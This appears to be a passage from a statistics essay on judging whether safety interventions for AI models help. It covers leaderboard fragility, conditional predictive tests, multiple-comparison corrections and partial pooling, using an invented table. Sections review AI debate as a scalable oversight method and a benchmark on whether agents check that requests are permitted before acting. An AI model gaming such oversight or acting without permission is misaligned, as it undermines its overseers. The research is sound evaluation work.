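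| Leaderboard | Datasets or tasks | Fails win rate | Fails effect size | Fails breakdown point | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (general knowledge) | 57 | 34% | 23% | 35% | 39% |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 39% | 22% | 36% | 44% |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 35% | 30% | 32% | 46% |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 21% | 26% | 41% | 42% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 34% | 22% | 47% | 54% |
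| TabArena, two classes (tabular data) | 30 | 38% | 28% | 59% | 61% |
| TabArena, several classes | 8 | 42% | 44% | 52% | 59% |
| TabArena, regression | 13 | 47% | 3% | 55% | 58% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error (time series) | 72 | 46% | 29% | 57% | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 60% | 55% | 75% | 75% |

Overall, about half of the comparisons were fragile. The last two rows cover the same models and data and differ only in the error measure. That change raised the share of fragile comparisons from 62% to 75%, because squared errors let a single unusual dataset dominate the mean.

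The 3% in the regression row is probably falsely reassuring. If one dataset accounts for the entire difference between two models, the effect size is 1/√k, where k is the number of datasets. For 13 datasets that is 0.28, which matches the average effect size Oh reports for this leaderboard, and the effect size varied little between pairs of models. The errors appear to be in each dataset's own units, so the dataset with the largest numbers may have decided most of the comparisons. The effect-size check can't detect this with fewer than 25 datasets, because 1/√k is then above 0.2.

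On HELM MMLU, fragility was more common among the top ten models (53% of pairs) than among the top 60 (20%), so the claims that attract the most attention are often the least secure. Using more of the 57 subjects did not reduce fragility, which Oh attributes to differences between tasks and their lack of independence. But even if the tasks were independent, adding more would not systematically improve the effect size or win rate, because these describe how much the results vary, not how precisely we know the mean. A significance test across datasets does gain power with more datasets. It found a difference in 75% of pairs on HELM MMLU, which has 57 subjects, and in 9% on Open ASR, which has eight datasets, although the two leaderboards had similar rates of fragility.

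The invented table passes all three checks. The intervention wins in five of eight conditions, or 62.5%, since Oh doesn't count ties as wins. The effect size is 1.6/3.9 ≈ 0.41. Removing A and B leaves a total of +1 point, and removing C as well makes it −3, so the breakdown point is 3/8, or 37.5%.

The win rate barely passes. If two of the 64 changed items in E had gone the other way, E would be a tie and the rate would be 50%. The effect size is also weaker evidence than it seems. Multiplying it by √8, the square root of the number of conditions, gives 1.2, which is the z of the random-effects average. By the same conversion, Oh's threshold of 0.2 corresponds to a z of only 0.6 with eight conditions, but 1.7 with 72.

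Most importantly for a safety evaluation, the table passes all three checks despite the 5-point loss in H. The checks can reveal a lead that depends on a few favorable datasets, but they can all miss a serious loss in one condition. Oh recommends factual wording such as "ranks first on this benchmark", along with win rates and effect sizes. For the invented table, a comparable statement is that the intervention lowered the failure rate by an average of 1.6 points over eight equally weighted conditions, with gains in five and a 5-point loss in H.

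## Using the intervention only where it helps

A developer who can tell the conditions apart may not have to accept the loss in H to get the gain in A. They could keep the models from before and after the intervention and send each request to whichever does better in that condition. If the intervention is a form of oversight, such as an extra reviewer, they could switch it on only for some requests. Either approach works only if the developer can predict beforehand whether the intervention will help with a given request.

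Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, developed a test for the same problem in forecasting. It checks whether current information can predict which of two forecasts will be more accurate at a future date, whereas earlier tests compared their average accuracy.

### The Giacomini-White test

The null hypothesis is that the expected loss differential is zero given everything known when the forecasts are made:

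E[d_{t+1} | information at time t] = 0.

To test it, the researcher chooses some *test variables* h_t, whose values are known at time t. If the null is true, none of them helps to predict the loss differential, so the expected value of h_t × d_{t+1} is zero for each one. In an earlier version of the paper, Giacomini and White (2003) suggest using the forecasts' recent relative performance, or indicators of the business cycle in case one method does better in recessions. For forecasts one period ahead, the statistic is

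T = n Z̄′ Ω̂⁻¹ Z̄,

where Z̄ contains the average of h_t × d_{t+1} for each test variable over n forecasts, and Ω̂ is the estimated matrix of their variances and covariances. If the null is true and n is large, T approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per test variable.

For the invented table, the natural test variables are eight indicators, one per condition, each equal to 1 for the items in that condition and 0 for all others. The statistic then reduces to a sum over conditions:

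T = Σ (fixed − broken)² / (fixed + broken)
= (28² + 20² + 16² + 12² + 4² + 0² + 8² + 20²)/64 = 32.25.

With eight degrees of freedom, the 5% threshold is 15.5, and chance alone would produce a value of 32.25 or higher less than once in 10,000 evaluations. We can therefore reject the hypothesis that the two versions perform equally well in every condition.

That isn't yet a reason to use the intervention selectively. If it had improved every condition by 4 points, T would be almost the same (32.0), and the developer should use it everywhere. In the invented table, most of T comes from differences between conditions (27.0 of it is Cochran's Q), but the Gail-Simon test did not establish that any of the true effects are harmful.

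The choice of test variables also matters because, as Giacomini and White warn, leaving out a relevant variable can make the test miss a real difference, and adding irrelevant ones weakens it. If H were the only condition with a nonzero result, T would be 6.25. That is significant if H's indicator is the only test variable, where the threshold is 3.84, but far from significant with all eight.

If the test rejects the null, the second step is to choose a forecasting method for the next period. The forecaster regresses the past loss differentials on the test variables, uses the latest values to predict the next differential, and picks the method with the lower predicted loss. They can require the predicted advantage to exceed some threshold. When the test variables are indicators for the eight conditions, the regression's predictions are the eight measured improvements. With a threshold of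 zero, the rule is to use the intervention in A to E and leave it out in G and H. F is a tie, so we leave it out there too.

### Whether the null hypothesis can be true

Giacomini and White assume that forecasters estimate their models on a *rolling window* of the most recent m observations, and that m stays bounded as the series grows. Estimation error therefore never disappears, and it counts as part of the forecasting method being tested.

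Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, argue that the null hypothesis can't hold under this scheme. With squared errors, the loss differential for an outcome y and forecasts f₁ and f₂ is

(y − f₁)² − (y − f₂)² = (f₁ + f₂ − 2y)(f₁ − f₂).

Both forecasts are known in advance, so unless they are identical, the expected differential is zero only if the expected outcome is exactly halfway between them, at (f₁ + f₂)/2. For this to hold in every period, the expected outcome would have to move with the forecasters' estimation errors. With a rolling window, both forecasts also use only the last m periods of data, so the null fails whenever older data affect the expected outcome, as they do in many standard economic models.

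Giacomini and White had already derived the halfway condition in 2003 and used it to generate artificial data for their simulations. The closest thing to a reply is McCracken's 2020 paper, also called *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*. McCracken constructed a case where the null holds: one forecast is always zero, the other is the average of the last R observations, and the expected value of the data is always half that average. Saying the null "cannot" hold is therefore too strong, but McCracken considers such examples strange and very unlikely to occur in economic data. If two banks' inflation forecasts satisfied the null, expected inflation would be halfway between them every month. A third bank's forecasts could satisfy the null against the first bank's only if they always matched the second bank's.

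If the null is almost always false, the test should usually reject it. But in most of McCracken's simulations with up to 175 forecasts, the test rejected a false null less than 30% of the time, so we can conclude very little from a non-significant result.

Zhu and Timmermann also looked at what happens if researchers interpret the test as one of equal accuracy *on average*, a hypothesis that can be true. The original statistic ignores correlation between successive loss differentials, because there would be none under the stricter null. With very skewed data and 20,000 forecasts, a nominal 5% test wrongly rejected equal average accuracy between 42% and 56% of the time. Splitting the series into two blocks and doing a t-test on their averages reduced this to 6% or 7%. But a t-test on two numbers needs a t of 12.7 to be significant, so it will miss many real differences.

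Most of this doesn't affect the invented table, because its items are independent and its null concerns only the condition each item belongs to. Such a null can easily be true, as it may be in F. The objection does apply if the developer wants to use the full text of each request to predict which version will do better on it. The null would then require the intervention to leave the chance of failure unchanged on every item, and hardly any real intervention would do that.

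### How a selective rule can look better than it is

A bigger problem for the developer is that the rule chooses its conditions using the same results that measure its success. Suppose the intervention does nothing anywhere. About half the conditions will still show an improvement by chance, and the rule will use the intervention in exactly those. Counting zero wherever the rule leaves it out, the average gain will appear to be

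2.0/√(2π) ≈ 0.8 points.

The table below compares four rules. The last column shows the average actual benefit of each if the intervention truly helped by 2 points in every condition.

| Rule for using the intervention | Measured gain in the invented table | Expected measured gain if it does nothing | Expected true gain if it helps by 2 points everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 1.6 | 0 | 2.0 |
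| Where the measured improvement is above 0 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Where the measured improvement is above 3.9 (significant) | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Everywhere except H, if chosen in advance | 2.3 | 0 | 1.8 |

If the intervention's true benefit were 2 points in every condition, the second rule would on average show a gain of 2.2 points but deliver only 1.7. It would look better than using the intervention everywhere but actually be worse, because it drops conditions where the intervention scored badly by chance. Requiring statistical significance removes most of the overestimate but also most of the real benefit.

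Doing the joint test first, as Giacomini and White propose, helps when the intervention does nothing, because the developer reaches the second step only 5% of the time. It doesn't help much when some effects are real. If the intervention worked only in conditions A and B, the joint test would usually reject the null, and chance gains in the other six would still add about 0.6 points to the rule's apparent success.

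Selective use is therefore justified only if the developer can recognize the condition before the model acts, named it before seeing the results, and has confirmed the difference on new items. A developer who comes up with the rule after seeing the table can still test it on new items. Using the intervention everywhere and using it only in A to E differ just in F, G and H, so the developer needs new items from those three conditions to choose between the two rules. The measured advantage of omitting the intervention in those conditions is 0.9 points (standard error 0.4). With 400 new items in each condition, the developer would detect a true advantage of that size only about half the time.

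H is easy to recognize if it is a language and much harder if it is something like "requests from users in distress". Suppose a filter catches 80% of H and wrongly flags 10% of other requests, and its mistakes are unrelated to how well the intervention works. Based on the measured improvements, turning the intervention off for flagged requests would then give an average gain of 1.9 points, compared with 2.3 for a perfect filter. If the filter caught only half of H and wrongly flagged 20% of other requests, the gain would be 1.5 points, less than from using the intervention everywhere.

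### Aspirin and star signs

A condition can be easy to recognize and still be useless for deciding where to use an intervention. The Second International Study of Infarct Survival (ISIS-2) gave aspirin or a placebo for a month to about 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks. Of the 8,587 patients on aspirin, 804 died of vascular causes, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 without it, a 23% reduction with a p-value below 0.000001 (Peto, 2011, *Current misconception 3*).

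The researchers then divided the patients by astrological sign. Aspirin appeared to halve mortality among Capricorns. The researchers combined the two signs with unpromising results, Libra and Gemini, and counted 150 deaths with aspirin and 147 without. Among everyone else, there were 654 deaths with aspirin and 869 without.

A doctor can find out a patient's star sign before prescribing anything, so star sign meets the requirement that the condition be known in advance. The statistical evidence also looks respectable. If similar numbers of patients in each group got aspirin and placebo, comparing aspirin's effect in Libra and Gemini with its effect in the other ten signs gives a z of about 2.4, close to the 2.5 against the intervention in H. But the researchers chose those two signs from 66 possible pairs after seeing the deaths.

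Real subgroups are more dangerous because people can think of reasons for their results. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial of aspirin for preventing strokes after a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. The trial suggested that women didn't benefit, but only 179 of its 585 patients were women. The US drug regulator approved aspirin for this use in men only, and didn't include women until 1998.

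Peto recommends specifying at most one subgroup in advance, along with the direction of the expected difference. Some heart attack trials did this with clot-dissolving drugs, which researchers expected to work better the sooner patients got them. Otherwise, Peto would usually trust the overall result more than the result in any subgroup. That is clearly right for star signs but less convincing for the invented table, where the conditions differ by more than chance would explain. Peto also suggests looking at a related outcome that gives more precise results, such as cancer recurrence instead of death. For a model evaluation, this could be a graded severity score or the failure rate over many answers to each item.

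### Debate as an oversight method

Developers could easily use debate selectively, because they can decide for each question whether to hold one. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks one of the answers. Researchers hope this will let people supervise systems that know more than they do. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, but they can also compare it with the judge answering alone.

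Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy and with the judge alone on nine tasks of 128 questions each. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and the four judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5. Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks. It clearly beat the judge alone only in reading tasks where the debaters could see an article and the judge couldn't, and even there Gemma didn't benefit. In text tasks where everyone had the same information, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1), and made Gemma and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate.

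This suggests using debate when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. A developer could apply this rule because they would know in advance who had seen the article. But all the judges did best when they read the article themselves, so the rule is useful only if giving the judge the information is impractical.

Kenton and colleagues also found that when the AI could choose which side to argue, judges caught its wrong choices much more often in debate than in consultancy, but did slightly worse in debate when it had chosen correctly. A developer couldn't use this result to hold debates only when the AI is wrong, because that would require already knowing the right answer.

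Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found something similar with people. They gave 192 participants four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could chat with a language model that had answered three of the four correctly. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading both arguments didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, and it made participants' stated confidence a less reliable guide to whether they were right. In an exploratory analysis, participants who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001). Even if that result holds up, it is a benefit of using the method on every question rather than a criterion for deciding when to use it.

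Developers could use what a judge already believes to recognize where debate helps. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half of the judges held mainstream views on the subject and half held skeptical ones. Judges were right 70.1% of the time after debate and 60.0% after consultancy. The advantage was 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptical ones, and only the first was statistically significant.

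Reserving debate for mainstream judges on this evidence would be a mistake. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points over their initial answers. Its advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges mostly because consultancy, the baseline, made them 7.5 points less accurate and made skeptical judges 5 points more accurate. The difference between the two advantages also has a z of only about 1.7 if we treat the judging sessions as independent, which they aren't quite.

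### Whether hidden information still decides the result

Two 2026 studies tested debate without giving the debaters hidden information. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and a critic shown the same problem as the judge agrees or disagrees with the solution. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is a fairer version of consultancy in which the proposer defends its own solution rather than an assigned answer.

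Debate improved judging in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. Macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, rose by 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 15.7 when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. The gain for two Qwen models was 14.0 points with one judge prompt and 7.3 with a simpler one. The other two pairings showed no significant change. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a developer could leave out the rebuttals.

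Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also checked less once there was a critic. Among correct verdicts by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the share that involved checking fell from 67–82% to 16–31%.

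This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the same five pairings it explains. An unrelated measure would have a one-in-ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two, and Elasky and colleagues considered several measures. They themselves call the condition a hypothesis.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), while consultancy produced no improvement. The percentages fit 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy. With so few judges, the final accuracies of 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy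 aren't significantly different. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the p-value for that is 1.0.

AI judges had mixed results. Without any instruction about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be chance (p = 0.068). Small open models mostly didn't benefit, even though they were much weaker than the debaters, so a large gap in ability is evidently not enough if the judge can't use the arguments.

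The results therefore don't support hidden information as the condition that decides whether debate helps. Debate helped Carro and colleagues' human judges and three of the five pairings without hidden information, and it failed for Gemma even with it. Giving only the debaters an article is probably just one way to provide them with something useful that the judge can check. The condition that Elasky and colleagues propose would cover both cases, but someone still has to test it on pairings other than the ones that suggested it.

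A developer can use questions with known answers to measure their own critic and judge models separately, predict whether debate will help, and then test the prediction by running debates on new questions. But debate is most needed for questions whose answers nobody can check, and there the developer would have to assume that the critic's advantage carries over.

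## Correcting for many comparisons

A developer who searches many conditions for one where an intervention helps may find one by chance. Suppose that an intervention does nothing in any of the eight conditions and the researcher tests each one at the 5% level. The probability of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34.

With 20 conditions it is 64%, and with 100 it is over 99%.

Four results in the invented table are significant on their own: the gains in A, B and C, and the loss in H. An intervention that did nothing would produce four or more significant results in only about 4 of 10,000 evaluations, so at least some of these effects are probably real, but it is hard to tell which.

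### Two error rates

Statisticians correct for many comparisons by limiting an error rate over a *family*, a set of comparisons that the researcher treats together. The *familywise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. A single false positive counts the same whether the family also contains 100 correct findings or none.

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed a more lenient measure than the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, where the share counts as zero if nothing is significant. If every null hypothesis is true, any significant result is a false positive and the two rates are equal. Otherwise the false discovery rate is smaller.

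### Three procedures on the invented table

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With eight results in the table, each needs a p-value below 0.05/8 = 0.00625, and only A, at 0.0005, meets that threshold. The correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 0.05, and *Dealing with multiple testing* (Pawitan and Sjölander, 2020) gives a short proof. If M₀ of the M null hypotheses are true, each true one has at most a 0.05/M chance of producing a false positive. The chance that at least one does is then at most M₀ × 0.05/M, which can't exceed 0.05 because M₀ is at most M.

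Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on this by testing the results in order, starting with the smallest p:

1. A's p of 0.0005 is below 0.05/8, so A is significant.
2. Seven results remain, so the next one needs a p below 0.05/7 ≈ 0.0071. B and H are tied at 0.012, which is too high.
3. The procedure stops at the first failure, and everything after A is non-significant.

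The limit can safely rise because all M₀ true null hypotheses are still among those left to test when the first false positive occurs. The limit at that step is therefore at most 0.05/M₀, and the chance that any of the M₀ p-values falls below it by luck is at most 5%. Holm's procedure never finds fewer effects than Bonferroni's, and *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results* (Aickin and Gensler, 1996) calls it "uniformly better". The advantage is small in a table of this size, where the second result needs an improvement of 5.4 points instead of 5.5.

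The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. The researcher again sorts the p-values, but compares the first with 1 × 0.05/8, the second with 2 × 0.05/8, and so on. The last result with a p-value at or below its limit is significant, along with every result before it. C is fourth, and its p-value of 0.046 is above its limit of 0.025. The results after C are also above their limits. The third p-value, 0.012, is below its limit of 0.019, so A, B and H are significant.

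The table below gives *adjusted* p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05.

| Condition (invented data) | Improvement (points) | p | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +7 | 0.0005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| B | +5 | 0.012 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| H | −5 | 0.012 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| C | +4 | 0.046 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| D | +3 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
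| G | −2 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| E | +1 | 0.62 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| F | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The researcher would report one gain and no harm with Bonferroni or Holm, but two gains and one harm with Benjamini-Hochberg. These results apply to the checkpoint, not the training method. With the assumed variation between runs included, no effect of the method was significant even before correction.

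The Benjamini-Hochberg result for H depends on the results for A and B. If the intervention had changed nothing in those two conditions, H would have had the smallest p-value, which would have needed to be below 0.00625, so the same 5-point loss would not have counted as a finding. The 5% rate is also an average over all the findings, so more than 5% of the reported *harms* could be false.

### How correction makes harm easier to dismiss

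Strict correction makes it harder for a developer to present a lucky result as a success, but also makes real harm harder to establish. If the intervention truly raises the failure rate in H by 5 points, an uncorrected test on 400 items detects the increase 71% of the time. A Bonferroni correction lowers this detection rate to 41% for eight tests and 20% for 60. A developer could therefore make a real harm non-significant by testing in more conditions. H's loss would remain significant with a Bonferroni correction for at most four tests.

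More data can make up for the lost power. With eight tests, the researcher needs about 800 items in H, instead of 500, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point loss.

Pawitan and Sjölander argue that the right balance between false positives and missed effects depends on how much harm each does, using genetics as an example. From the 1980s to the early 2000s, researchers tested individual genes suspected of causing complex diseases, and few of the findings held up. When researchers could test a million genetic variants at once, geneticists accepted a significance threshold of 0.00000005, even though it would miss real effects, because they had already wasted so much work on false leads.

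In a safety evaluation, missing a real loss is worse than raising a false alarm, because a missed harm reaches users, while a false alarm about H means testing another few hundred items. It therefore makes sense to correct claimed gains strictly and losses less strictly, provided the researcher decides this in advance. With no correction for losses, an intervention that does nothing will show at least one significant loss in 1 − 0.975⁸ ≈ 18% of evaluations. That is acceptable if a loss leads to a test on new items, but less so if it leads the researcher to abandon the intervention. Measures that must not get worse, called guardrails, need a different kind of test.

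### Which comparisons belong to the family

Which tests to correct for depends on the claim. The claim that the intervention helped in at least one condition needs a correction for all eight, since any of them could show an improvement by chance. A's adjusted p of 0.004 is enough to establish that claim. The claim that the intervention helped on average needs no correction because it rests on one test, and the claim that it helped in every condition doesn't need one either.

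Claims about single conditions are more controversial. In *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024), Mark Rubin calls it a fallacy to use a family's error rate to draw conclusions about individual hypotheses. On this view, a researcher who wants to know about H should test it at the 5% level, whatever happened in the other conditions. That is reasonable if the researcher was interested in H from the start. But a researcher who singles out B because it was significant is really claiming that the intervention helped somewhere.

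Pawitan and Sjölander show how much can depend on such intentions. In one study, researchers compared a cancer drug with a placebo on ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value was 0.007, for the Karnofsky index, which measures how well patients function in daily life. A Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.07. The researchers could have used the uncorrected 0.007 if they had named the index as their main interest beforehand. Another group that studied only this index and asked for the data could apparently have claimed a significant result that the original researchers couldn't.

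Even a single test can have this problem. Suppose a scientist gets a z of 2.1 from 100 observations, which would normally be significant. If the scientist had planned to collect 100 more after a non-significant result, the plan allowed two chances at significance, and keeping the overall error rate at 5% requires a z of 2.18. The result is therefore not significant, even though the scientist never collected the second 100 observations.

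Researchers also apply the rules inconsistently. Geneticists correct for the million variants they test against one trait, but not for the number of traits they study. Researchers could avoid most corrections by publishing each result in a separate paper.

Regulators require clinical trial researchers to state their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which settles which family of comparisons to correct for. A safety researcher can do the same, and can also publish every comparison with its uncorrected p-value so that readers who think a different family is appropriate can redo the correction.

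Some methods let researchers choose which results to focus on after seeing the data. Pawitan and Sjölander describe one by Goeman and Solari, called "cherry picking", which gives a lower limit on the number of real effects in any group of results. In the cancer study, it shows with 95% confidence that at least one of the top three results is real. For A, B and H, it shows that at least two are real, but not whether the second is B's gain or H's loss. That finding depends on the approximate p-values, and with the exact sign test the method shows only that at least one is real.

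### Conditions that share items

The Bonferroni correction doesn't require independent tests, because its proof only adds up probabilities. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) are mistaken when they write, in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, that it implicitly assumes independence. But the correction is stricter than necessary when the tests are positively correlated, as they are when the same 400 items appear in eight prompt formats, because there are then effectively fewer than eight chances of a lucky result.

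Resampling methods estimate this from the data. The researcher flips a coin for each item and, if it lands heads, swaps the item's before and after verdicts in all eight formats. This removes any effect of the intervention but keeps the correlation between formats. The researcher then recalculates the eight z-scores, records the largest absolute value, and repeats the process 10,000 times. The new threshold is the value that only 5% of these recorded values exceed.

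Resampling helps most when the conditions' z-scores are highly correlated. The Bonferroni threshold for eight tests is a z of 2.73. If the z-scores have a correlation of 0.5, resampling lowers the threshold only slightly, to about 2.65. With a correlation of 0.9, the threshold falls to about 2.35, and B and H, at 2.5 and −2.5, would be significant too.

After finding A significant, the researcher can repeat the procedure with the remaining seven conditions, much as in Holm's method. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) proves in general that such step-by-step versions are valid if they meet a simple requirement. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less flexible. It originally assumed independent tests, though later work extended it to some kinds of dependence.

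### The case against correcting

Rothman's *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990) makes the best-known case against all of these procedures. According to Pawitan and Sjölander, Rothman held that correction makes sense only if researchers make two assumptions.

One is the "universal null hypothesis", that chance could plausibly explain every result in the family. The Bonferroni correction doesn't need this assumption. As Andrew Frane points out, it controls the familywise error rate even if only some of the null hypotheses are true, since the M₀ in the proof can be any number from zero to M. Rothman also objects that science presupposes regular laws of nature, and that data from real observations are not random numbers. But chance is a realistic explanation in model evaluations, where Xu and colleagues found that many verdicts changed between two tests of an unchanged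 model.

The other assumption is that nobody would want to investigate a result that chance could have produced. Rothman thinks that scientists should follow up unusual findings and accept that some will turn out to be wrong. This is good advice for H, where a follow-up takes few resources, but a researcher can report that H's loss is not significant after correction and still collect new items. The objection is stronger against readers who treat a non-significant result as if it showed that nothing happened.

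Rothman also argues, correctly, that reducing false positives increases the number of missed effects, and the power figures for H show how large that increase can be. But both errors do harm, so the harms need to be weighed against each other. Pawitan and Sjölander add that scientists can treat findings as provisional, while the public wants a definite answer and doesn't like being misled. A developer's announcement that a new method makes a model safer is closer to a claim made to the public than to a provisional finding shared among scientists.

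Gelman and colleagues have a different objection. They doubt that a true effect is ever exactly zero, at least in social science, so they see little point in controlling how often researchers wrongly reject the hypothesis of zero effect. They worry more that researchers will get the direction of an effect wrong or badly misjudge its size.

The premise that effects are never exactly zero is only partly right for AI interventions. Further training changes so much of a model that an effect of exactly zero is unlikely, but an oversight filter that never triggers in some condition has no effect there. Controlling false positives also limits how often researchers get the direction of an effect wrong. If the true improvement is tiny, an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level will still show a significant loss almost 2.5% of the time, so a researcher who tests many such conditions will eventually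 report harm where there is a slight benefit.

Gelman and colleagues accept that correction can be useful when effects are close to zero. They discuss a survey analysis that found very attractive parents had more daughters, with a p-value of 0.015. They count 20 comparisons the analyst could have made, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0025. Since real differences in sex ratio are usually under one percentage point, they say that correction "may not be such a bad idea" here, although a better analysis would make it unnecessary.

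### Partial pooling

Gelman and colleagues mainly object that correction leaves the estimates unchanged. After a Bonferroni correction, the estimate for A is still +7 points, but its interval is wider. They would instead change the estimates with a *multilevel model*, which treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution. The model moves each estimate towards the overall mean, and it moves noisier estimates further. This is called *partial pooling*, a compromise between using one average for all conditions and estimating each condition separately.

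For the invented table, the formula is

pooled estimate = 1.6 + [τ²/(τ² + SE²)] × (measured improvement − 1.6),

where 1.6 is the mean improvement, SE is the standard error of 2.0 points, and τ is the spread of the true improvements, about 3.4 points. The fraction is 11.4/15.4 ≈ 0.74, so each estimate keeps about three quarters of its distance from the mean. For A this gives 1.6 + 0.74 × 5.4 ≈ 5.6 points.

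| Condition (invented data) | Measured improvement | Pooled estimate | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +7 | +5.6 | under 0.1% |
| B | +5 | +4.1 | 1% |
| C | +4 | +3.4 | 2% |
| D | +3 | +2.6 | 6% |
| E | +1 | +1.2 | 25% |
| F | 0 | +0.4 | 40% |
| G | −2 | −1.1 | 73% |
| H | −5 | −3.3 | 97% |

The last column is the probability that the true effect is negative, if the model is right. For H, the 95% interval runs from −6.7 to +0.1 and barely includes zero, so the effect is "not significant", as it is under Holm's procedure. A 97% probability of harm and an expected loss of about 3 points are more useful to a developer than that label, because the developer can weigh them directly against the gains elsewhere.

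These figures depend on τ. If τ is 1.7 points, the lower end of its confidence interval, H's pooled estimate is −1.2 and the probability of harm is 81%. If τ is 7.7 points, the upper end, the estimate is −4.6 and the probability is 99%. Gelman and colleagues recommend a fully Bayesian calculation, which averages over the possible values of τ instead of fixing it at one.

When the measured effects differ no more than chance would explain, pooling can remove reversals altogether. Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with Donald Rubin's 1981 analysis of coaching for the SAT, a US college entrance exam, at eight high schools. The measured effects ranged from −3 to +28 points, with standard errors between 9 and 18. The pooled estimates ranged from +5 to +11, and the two negative results, −3 and −1, became +6 and +5.

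They also ran 1,000 simulations of the eight schools and compared every pair of schools in each. When the true effects varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, 7% of comparisons were significant without pooling, and 37% of those had the wrong sign. With pooling, 0.5% were significant, and 11% of those had the wrong sign. At least one comparison was significant in 47% of simulations without pooling and 5% with it, so pooling had much the same effect as a correction. The simulations favor pooling somewhat, because they draw the true effects from the normal distribution that the pooling model assumes.

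Pooling can still mislead in a safety evaluation. Gelman and colleagues say that it is natural when all the estimates measure the same phenomenon and nobody has prior reason to expect one to be larger than another. If A to G test for rudeness and H tests for help with weapons, the rudeness results are not evidence that the loss in H is smaller than it looks, but the model will shrink that loss anyway. Gelman and colleagues handle this kind of problem by building known differences into the model, and they note that ordinary corrections also treat all comparisons alike. But with only one condition like H, the data can't show how it differs from the rest, so it is safer to estimate H by itself.

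### Correction in two recent evaluations

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) used a different family of comparisons for each part of the study. The benchmark tests whether AI agents in simulated companies check that a request is permitted before carrying it out. Each task has one version that the agent should refuse and one that it should carry out. An experiment with 29 tasks, six models and 2,784 runs varied whether the request reminded the agent to check, and whether the agent could find the deciding fact in one lookup or had to combine several records.

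They planned three primary comparisons of safety, corrected with Holm's procedure, and 60 secondary ones, corrected with Benjamini-Hochberg. The primary comparisons were the effect of the reminder with one lookup (+0.3 percentage points), its effect with several records (+2.3 points), and the difference between the two. Their adjusted p-values were 0.84, 0.37 and 0.37. Because the secondary comparisons were corrected separately, they didn't make the primary tests stricter.

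After finding problems with four tasks, Zhao and Lin repeated the analysis without them. The reminder's effect with several records was +3.0 points, with an unadjusted 95% interval from 0.6 to 5.7, but its adjusted p was 0.08. They kept the planned result as the main one because they chose which tasks to exclude after seeing the data. The correction covers only the three planned tests, so it can't account for that choice.

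In a further experiment, they tested five additions to the prompt on three outcomes each, and controlled the false discovery rate at 10% across the 15 comparisons. Five comparisons were significant after this correction, including a 6.3-point rise in safety from a general checklist. The checklist also lowered the share of legitimate tasks that the agents completed by 5.2 points, but this change was not significant (interval −10.9 to +0.6). A reader who looked only at the significant results would see the gain in safety and miss this possible drop in completed tasks. The share of task pairs in which the agents got both versions right rose by only 1.7 points (interval −5.2 to +9.2).

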